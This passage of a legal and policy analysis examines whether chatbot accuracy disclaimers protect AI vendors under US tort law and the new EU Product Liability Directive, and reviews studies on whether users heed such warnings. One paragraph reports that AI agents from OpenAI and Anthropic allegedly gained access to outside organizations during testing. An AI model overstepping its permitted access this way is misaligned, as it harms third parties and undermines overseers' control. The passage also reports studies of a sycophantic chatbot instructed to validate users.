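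When his mother once asked him whether the chatbot was always reliable, he swore that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right", according to the complaint, as reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). The parents can cite this exchange to show that a general notice either had not reached him or had not persuaded him. OpenAI can reply that if he ignored his mother's doubts, he would have ignored a better notice too. The parents' strongest answer would be that she questioned the chatbot in general, whereas a warning about the specific combination of drugs would have told him that taking them together that night could kill him.

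The parents also want the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records and get personalized advice. This service looks more like the hospital in *Tunkl* than a gym, so OpenAI might find it harder to enforce a negligence waiver.

In the second case, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in July 2026 after a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, although the Nelson family had sued two months earlier.

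Winters had consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. His complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and that he would need professional attention only after another eight to ten episodes (Quartz, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* reports that ChatGPT also allegedly told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous".

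MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, which is close to the company's disclaimer. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave Winters the opposite advice, telling him specifically when he would and would not need a professional. The disclaimer had told him only in general terms to check important information. A jury could easily conclude that the specific advice canceled out the general warning, as in the antibiotic case. But OpenAI can argue that an adult with months of symptoms should have seen a doctor anyway.

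Engadget describes the claims as negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. If Winters relies on negligence, he may have to argue that the terms are not a valid waiver. Under *Vandermark*, he would not need that argument in a strict liability claim.

Another man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. No reported ruling in these suits has yet addressed a warning or waiver. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, said of OpenAI's terms on professional advice, "who knows if this is going to be sufficient."

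### A different duty to warn: the Florida State shooting

OpenAI is also defending suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss one by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

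In this case, a warning would have had to reach the police or the potential victims. An accuracy disclaimer is irrelevant because the gunman's victims never read ChatGPT's answers, and knowing that some were wrong would not have helped them. The question is whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and had a legal duty to act on what it knew. Courts have long been reluctant to hold people responsible for failing to stop strangers' crimes, though a company that records and analyzes a conversation knows more about the speaker than most strangers do.

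The latest reported step in the litigation is an October filing in which a widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Tesla had warned its driver

No American jury has decided how much legal weight a chatbot's warning carries, so the best available comparison is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and while he bent down to look for it, the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

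Tesla had told drivers, in the manual and on the car's screen, to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He accepted much of the blame but testified that he had "trusted the technology too much". The claimants argued that Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing had encouraged them to rely on Autopilot.

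On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

The warnings probably helped Tesla, since the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to a driver who had disregarded them. But the jury still held Tesla partly liable and awarded punitive damages of more than four times its share of the compensation. The comparison with AI vendors is imperfect, because a car is plainly a product, so Tesla could not use the arguments about information and speech that protect publishers. Tesla had also given its system a name that suggested the car could drive itself.

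### The user and the relative

If the tenfold-dose case went to court in California and the judge treated the chatbot as a product, the "as is" clause and $100 cap in the terms the user accepted would not affect a strict liability claim for his $50,000 hospital bill. If the judge treated it as a service, the user would have to sue for negligence and persuade the judge not to enforce the cap. He could argue that medical information is too important for such a limit, or that the cap does not clearly cover negligence. Whether the chatbot is a product or a service, he might have to make his case to an arbitrator instead of a judge.

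The on-screen notice would probably not defeat the user's claim that the vendor should have checked the dose against a pharmaceutical reference. It might not defeat his failure-to-warn claim either, because it was so general. But he would need to convince the jury that he would have consulted a pharmacist if the notice had been better. The drug's label may be stronger evidence for the vendor than the notice, since prescription drugs normally come with directions. If the labeled dose was 5 milligrams and the user took 50, a jury could assign him a large share of the fault.

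The relative never agreed to a waiver or an arbitration clause, so they can go straight to court. They also never saw the notice, but a vendor can sometimes satisfy its duty to warn third parties by warning the user, if it can reasonably expect the user to protect them. The vendor would argue that the user should have checked the dose before giving the drug to anyone, but even if the user was at fault, that doesn't excuse a design that produced the wrong dose. The vendor could also argue that the relative was careless to take someone else's prescription drug without asking a pharmacist.

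Suppose the relative's hospital bill is also $50,000, the relative is not at fault, and the jury divides responsibility as it did in *Benavides*, with 67% for the user and 33% for the vendor. In Florida, where each defendant generally pays only its own share, the vendor would owe $16,500. In California, the relative could collect the full $50,000 from the vendor, and the vendor could then try to recover the user's share from the user. Even in California, the vendor would owe only 33% of any damages for pain and suffering.

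## What do the new EU product liability rules do to disclaimers?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive stops AI vendors from using contract terms to limit what they owe people injured by a defective system. It also makes it hard to argue that a warning made the system safe. Vendors can still argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product, or that the claimant's loss is a kind the Directive does not cover.

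The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that companies first supply or bring into use in the EU from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left a one-day gap between the old rules and the new ones. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) closed the gap in May.

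### Software becomes a product

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that it was disputed whether this included software. Article 4 of the new Directive lists software by name. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that courts use to interpret the articles, covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A vendor therefore cannot avoid these rules by calling its chatbot an online service, as OpenAI does in California.

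The rules also cover free chatbots if the vendor supplies them in the course of a commercial activity. The main exception is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside such an activity. A volunteer who posts a model online would not be liable for its errors, but a company that built the model into a paid dosing app could be.

A deployer can also count as a manufacturer. If the clinic put its own name on a dosing app built on a vendor's model, an injured patient could claim compensation from the clinic as the maker of the app, and from the vendor as the maker of a defective component. Either might have to pay the full amount. If the vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

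### Contract terms cannot limit an injury claim

Article 15 requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person. An "as is" clause, a $100 liability cap and a term making users solely responsible for outputs therefore have no effect on a claim under the Directive. The user need not show that the term was unfair or that he never agreed to it, as he might have to under contract law.

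Article 12 of the 1985 directive already barred such clauses, so the maker of a defective kettle could not disclaim liability for burns. The main change for AI vendors is that the ban now clearly covers software.

The new Directive also removes a limit on liability that did not depend on contracts. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a summary by the German chambers of industry and commerce, lists the end of these caps first among the changes. Their removal could matter a great deal for AI, because one faulty model can give thousands of people the same dangerous answer.

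But Article 15 protects only the injured person, so companies can still agree on how to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose the patient recovers €50,000 from the clinic, which then asks the vendor to reimburse it. National law governs that second claim, and the vendor could cite the cap in its business contract ($6,000 in the earlier example). The clinic could then be left paying most of the €50,000.

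### Can a warning make a chatbot safe?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling, instructions and presentation, so a vendor can offer its accuracy disclaimer as evidence.

Under Recital 31 of the new rules, a warning is not enough to make "an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A disclaimer that an AI system "can make mistakes" is weaker than such a list.

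Some tension remains between Article 7 and the recital, because the way a vendor presents a product affects what people may expect from it. If a vendor sells a chatbot as a drafting tool and makes it decline questions about doses, the public can hardly expect reliable doses. But if the chatbot answers "50 milligrams" with a notice underneath, the vendor has changed only the label. Article 7 is binding and the recital only guides interpretation, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how much a label counts.

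The test also concerns what the public at large is *entitled* to expect. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes, but they may still be entitled to expect that a chatbot won't get a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten. This test is less favorable to vendors than California's consumer expectations test, under which a familiar warning may lower expectations.

Terms that ban medical use would not necessarily help the vendor either. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recital gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who skips a check because the answer looks exact makes a similarly predictable mistake.

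Unlike many American claimants, the user does not have to propose a safer design. Evidence of one would still help, but under Article 7(3) a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The user would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to check doses against a pharmaceutical reference. If the vendor added the check later, the update would not by itself prove that the older version was defective.

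### Is a wrong answer information or a software defect?

Recital 13 also contains the vendor's best defense, which is that information is not "to be considered a product". Product liability rules therefore do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This reflects the Court of Justice's position in a case about a newspaper's inaccurate advice on using horseradish as a remedy.

On December 31, 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* ran a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. According to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*, the column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

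In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that harmful health advice in a printed newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The 1985 directive covered movable items but not services, and the court regarded health advice as a service. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered*, a commentary on the case, quotes the court's view that the advice was "unrelated to the printed newspaper, which constitutes its medium". *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by the barristers' chambers 2TG, explains that a defect had to lie in characteristics inherent to the product. The publisher could still be liable under other rules, such as those on negligence.

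An AI vendor would point out that the tenfold dose closely resembles this case. The newspaper was wrong by a factor of 60 and the chatbot by a factor of 10, and in both cases the injury happened only because a reader followed the text. The vendor could add that it would be odd to hold a company strictly liable for a sentence in a chat window but not the publisher of an e-book containing the same sentence. The Munich court's description of AI Overviews as Google's own statements would fit this argument, although it came from a different area of law.

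The user would reply that the newspaper was sound as a physical object and the mistake came from a columnist. A chatbot produces the mistake itself, and its purpose is to produce answers, so a tendency to get doses wrong is a characteristic of the product. The examples in recital 13 are media files, e-books and source code, which all exist before anyone opens them. The chatbot's answer did not exist until the software ran, and the same recital refers to damage that software causes "through its execution".

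Other recitals give the user some support. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. Recital 17 covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. Data can therefore be part of a product, even when a person decides what to do with it.

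Recital 16 is more ambiguous. It treats digital files that control machines, such as designs for 3D printers, as products because they contain "functional information". The user could argue that a dose is functional information too. The vendor could reply that these files operate a machine directly, and that lawmakers would not have needed a special rule for them if useful information already counted as a product.

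The user has the better argument when the software introduced the error. If a drug guide correctly lists a dose of 5 milligrams and the chatbot changes it to 50, the software has failed at its task, which looks like a defect. If the guide contained a misprint and the chatbot quoted it accurately, the software worked but the information was wrong, much as in *Krone*. Many real errors will be harder to classify, because a model that answers from its training data may have no identifiable source. An app that calculates doses would be easier to treat as defective than a general-purpose chatbot. An AI agent that set an infusion pump to the wrong rate would be easier still, because nobody would have to read and act on its output for the injury to occur.

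Legal scholars were already debating this boundary. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the result in *Krone* but not all of the court's reasoning. A chapter section in the German book *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* describes the new software liability as service liability "by the back door". The Court of Justice has not yet applied the new text to an AI answer.

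### Which losses count?

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for the types of damage in Article 6:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

A clinic run as a company therefore has no claim for the €40,000 of drugs it wrote off. A doctor who owned the clinic personally would have no claim either, because the drugs were for professional use and were not damaged. Recital 24 also excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination unless they accompany one of the listed types of damage. The pharmacist whom the chatbot falsely accused of losing her license would have to sue for defamation. The new rules do not change the effect of the vendor's disclaimers on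 any of these claimants.

The new rules cover psychological harm, which could be important for people who say a chatbot reinforced their delusions, as claimants allege in California. Such people would still face the argument that conversations are information.

The rule on data may matter most for agents. If an agent deleted a user's family photos, the vendor might have to pay for recovering them, and the user could not have waived that right by contract. The vendor would owe nothing for recovery if the user could restore the photos from a backup at no cost. It would also owe nothing for files that the user also used for work, although physical property used both at home and for work, such as a laptop, is covered.

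### What if the user ignored the notice?

A warning may reduce the damages even if it cannot make a chatbot safe. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The example in recital 55 is someone who negligently fails to install an update. A vendor would argue that taking 50 milligrams without following an instruction to check the dose is at least as careless.

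The effect would be much like that of comparative fault in American cases. The dose printed on the drug's label would again be stronger evidence against the user than a general notice would be.

The relative is in a much better position in the EU than in the United States. Under Article 13(1), the vendor cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. The user who read the answer and handed over the drug is a third party in the relative's claim. If the chatbot was defective, the relative could recover the whole €50,000 from the vendor, even if the user was mostly to blame. In Florida, the vendor would generally owe only its own share.

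The vendor might then recover some of the money from the user under national law. It could also argue, as in the United States, that the relative was careless to take the drug. But it could not blame the relative for ignoring a notice that only the user saw.

### Proving that the chatbot was defective

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The vendor may also have to compile new documents from its records. In the tenfold dose example, the user would want the results of any tests of the chatbot on medical questions. If these showed that the vendor knew which drugs its chatbot often got wrong, the vendor would find it harder to defend a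 notice that mentioned none of them.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle.

It could be hard to decide whether a tenfold error is an obvious malfunction. Nobody would dispute that the number was wrong, but the vendor could cite its accuracy disclaimer to argue that occasional wrong answers are part of a chatbot's normal operation. That argument would be awkward for the vendor, because it would mean conceding that its product routinely exposes people to the danger.

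A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They then have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how the AI system works. This addresses a difficulty in American cases, where nobody can trace a model's output to specific programming. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the user misread the answer.

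Vendors also have a "development risk" defense if they can prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. An accuracy disclaimer makes this harder to argue, since a company that warns about wrong answers evidently knows its product gives them. The vendor would have to argue that a more specific flaw was undiscoverable. Member states may restrict the defense. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will still exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

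### How an update can bring in an older chatbot

By default, the 1985 directive, not the new rules, governs a chatbot launched before December 9, 2026, so an injured user might still have to argue that software is a product.

A major change can bring an older product under the new rules. Under recital 40, a product that is substantially modified through an update, or through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. If no specific safety rule defines "substantial modification", Article 4 sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

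If a vendor launched a chatbot in 2024 as a writing assistant and in February 2027 added a feature that reads medical records and suggests doses, the update would change the product's purpose and create a new hazard, so the updated chatbot would probably come under the new rules. A minor bug fix would not bring it under them. Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify. The user could argue that the new model makes it a new product, while the vendor might say that it had planned for upgrades from the start. If courts generally accept the user's view, the old rules will matter for only a short time.

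Once the new rules apply, a vendor cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after launch if the defect came from software still under the vendor's control. Most online chatbots stay under their vendor's control for as long as they run.

### Germany is ready, but many countries may not be

Member states must turn the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws, and seven more had taken first steps. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

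Germany has since transposed the EU rules in a new act that replaces its Product Liability Act of 1989. Januschewsky reports that parliament passed the act on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. The law firm CMS described the ministry's draft as essentially a one-to-one transposition, so German courts will face the same uncertainty about information as courts elsewhere in the EU. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, likewise expects that courts will have to decide when software errors lead to compensation.

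Austria, where the horseradish case began, is behind in adopting the new rules. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on October 23 and the consultation closed on November 12, but there was still no government bill on December 4.

Delay matters because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. If Austria misses the deadline, a user in Vienna may have to rely on the old Austrian law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. A user in Munich with the same injury could rely on the new German act. National laws should eventually be nearly identical, because member states may not offer more or less protection except where the Directive allows it. But Reed Smith notes that proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions, and questions whether the Directive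 permits this.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims under national law. Such claims can cover losses that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament on October 22, 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right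 member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

The new Product Liability Directive already puts AI systems and phone chargers under the same rules, which weakens the phone charger argument. Van Sparrentak's other demand, for a law that also covers testing and development, addresses a real gap, because under Article 11 a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

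Recent incidents have drawn attention to that gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says members of parliament are concerned that companies' experiments can harm people and businesses who have little protection. The Commission is looking into reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents gained access to outside organizations during testing. A business whose systems an agent broke into could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can. The AI Act does not fill the gap either, because a regulator's fine does not compensate the victim.

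Such a business would never have accepted the vendor's terms, so a disclaimer would not block its claim. A paying customer like the clinic would gain little from fault being easier to prove unless a revived law also overrode the liability cap in its contract.

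## Do people take notice of accuracy disclaimers?

In most experiments, a general notice about errors does little to change how people use AI answers. That matters in court, where judges and juries have to decide whether a warning was adequate and what a reasonable reader would have believed. It also matters for the economic case for disclaimers, which depends on users checking a chatbot's answers or relying on them less once they know it can be wrong.

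Either side in a lawsuit can use this evidence. The user who took 50 milligrams can cite it to argue that "can make mistakes" was an inadequate warning. The vendor can reply that if people ignore notices, a better one wouldn't have prevented the injury. The user then needs evidence that some other kind of notice works.

### Tests of fixed notices

The most direct test used ChatGPT's own wording. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three written cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, the student read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

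This result is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students already rejected about 85% of the advice, so a notice could not have reduced their reliance much further. The estimate is also imprecise (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so a large effect in either direction remains possible. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the experiment could not show whether a notice helps people reject wrong advice.

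A notice helped with one of two tasks in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Four hundred online workers answered difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answers. For about 100 of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot "may not have complete information about your context".

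On the logic questions, people who disagreed with wrong advice switched to it 56% of the time without the reminder and 44% with it. With the reminder, they were no less willing to accept correct advice. The overall improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. On the bean-jar task, the reminder did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The reminder was part of the advice, so people were more likely to read it than small type under a chat box.

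A notice can make people trust a chatbot less without making them less likely to follow it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.18, both small effects. But it did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

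That experiment was about flattery, and people may find it harder to discount praise than a wrong number. Its results also don't rule out a small effect on behavior. Still, they are a reason for caution if a vendor defends its notice with a survey showing that users who see it trust the chatbot less.

Some people don't take in a notice even when researchers show it to them. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports three experiments, conducted with Joachim Kimmerle, on science articles that readers believed an AI had written or helped to write. In the third, 154 of 665 participants failed a short test on the notice they had just seen, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Among the rest, those who had read about the technology's limitations rated the source as slightly more credible than others did. For articles attributed to AI alone, they gave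 an average rating of 5.66 out of 7, compared with 5.25 among people who saw no notice. Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggest that any extra information about a technology, even about its weaknesses, may make it seem more trustworthy.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed this literature and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. However, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom experiment in which a disclaimer made students rely less on a chatbot's wrong guidance.

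### Doubts about a particular answer

People respond more when the doubt is about the answer they are reading. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. UC Irvine (2025) describes similar experiments in which opening an answer with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" strongly affected people's confidence. People also trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra text did not make them more accurate.

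Such hedges help users only if they appear more often on wrong answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so a missing disclaimer was not a useful sign that an answer was safe.

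Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that GPT-4o had been least certain of when generating its advice. On the logic questions, people switched to wrong advice 38% of the time, down from 56%. They also accepted correct advice less often (52%, down from 66%), although that difference could be due to chance.

Links to sources let users check answers for themselves, but evidence is mixed on whether they reduce reliance on wrong answers. According to Blanchard and colleagues, one large experiment linked citations to lower reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, those who had initially been right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when they thought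 a cited source supported it. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it. AI assistance still raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Notices that list the kinds of question an AI system tends to get wrong look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment covering three types of task, in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI system tended to fail. This is the best support for the user's claim that a warning about drug doses would have worked. But none of the studies in the review compared topics, so it is unclear whether such a warning would make people check a dose more carefully than a recipe.

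### How often do people check?

In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified some chatbot answers but not all. Another 39 said they never did, and only 14 said they always did, although OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate every output before relying on it.

Researchers have observed that people do little to check AI answers. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. Users were still generally satisfied with the answers.

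Warnings can even make checking seem less necessary. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants used a browser extension that alerted them to risks during their chatbot conversations, and they reported verifying answers less often while it was on than in the week before. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the tool to do some of the checking. Most participants later said that they verified more once they stopped using the extension, so the alerts may have had a delayed benefit. These findings are all self-reported.

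Vendors also cannot assume that users will learn from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed science and reasoning questions with chatbots of differing reliability. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-correct chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-correct chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

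People in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check against. Someone asking about an unfamiliar drug is in a similar position. In the tenfold-dose case, the user doesn't find out that the answer was wrong until they are in hospital.

### The decline of medical disclaimers inside answers

A chatbot can also include a warning in its answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer models rarely include one. In early 2025 they put 500 medical questions to models released since 2022, three times each, and counted the answers that included a warning that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

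| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most cautious model in this table, included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the category closest to the tenfold dose.

For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the paper's own data. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%, which is still lower than the 2023 figure.

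Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out advice to see a doctor, so these numbers do not show that chatbots stopped giving it. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted that advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. More urgent symptoms generally received more urgent advice.

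For most patients, "see a doctor about this" is more useful than "I am not a doctor". But Reis and colleagues studied only people with undiagnosed symptoms who were not yet in treatment, so their result may not apply to someone asking how much of a prescribed drug to take.

Newer measurements vary widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a health disclaimer in every answer to a text question but in none of their answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o added one to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in that model's late-2024 answers about other medical images. The rate evidently depends on the question, the version of the model and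 what researchers count as a disclaimer, so a vendor that wants to rely on such a warning in court will need the record of the actual conversation.

### Unread terms and repeated warnings

The terms of use contain vendors' most detailed warnings, but few people open them. The best evidence predates chatbots and concerns online contracts in general. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause.

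An on-screen notice avoids that problem, but regular users see it so often that they may stop noticing it. Researchers have studied this effect in other kinds of software. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but fell less if the warning's appearance kept changing. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that alerts doctors to unsafe prescriptions. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts, often because they were irrelevant to the patient.

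Bo and colleagues suspect that fixed chatbot notices lose their effect in the same way, but they could not test this because each participant answered only four questions. If they are right, a warning that appears only beside risky answers should stay effective longer than one that appears beside every answer.

### Professionals who should have known

Lawyers have strong reasons to check their sources, yet some have filed documents citing cases that an AI system invented. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by May 14, 2026. Some of these involve people representing themselves, and nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI contained no errors, so the count doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check. Still, the problem has persisted despite years of publicity, court sanctions and on-screen notices. Courts have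 treated these errors as the lawyer's own failure to verify, but those rulings concern a lawyer's duties to the court and have little bearing on a layperson at home.

Training doesn't fully protect professionals either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group. That group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. If doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of instruction, a one-line disclaimer is unlikely to do much to protect patients.

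### Would people behave differently outside the laboratory?

People may be more careful when their own health is at stake. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents for correct answers, and they could not follow the reminder to verify the advice because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Someone about to take a drug has a much better reason to check, and usually has a label to read.

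Other features of the experiments probably make notices look more effective than they are. Bo and colleagues had people answer each question before seeing the advice, which encouraged them to think for themselves, while many chatbot users ask the chatbot before trying to answer the question. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also read more carefully than ordinary users do.

Several experiments used GPT-4o or planted errors at a fixed rate, and current models answer many of the same questions correctly. As errors become rarer, checking every answer takes the same effort but catches fewer mistakes, so people who check less are not necessarily careless. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

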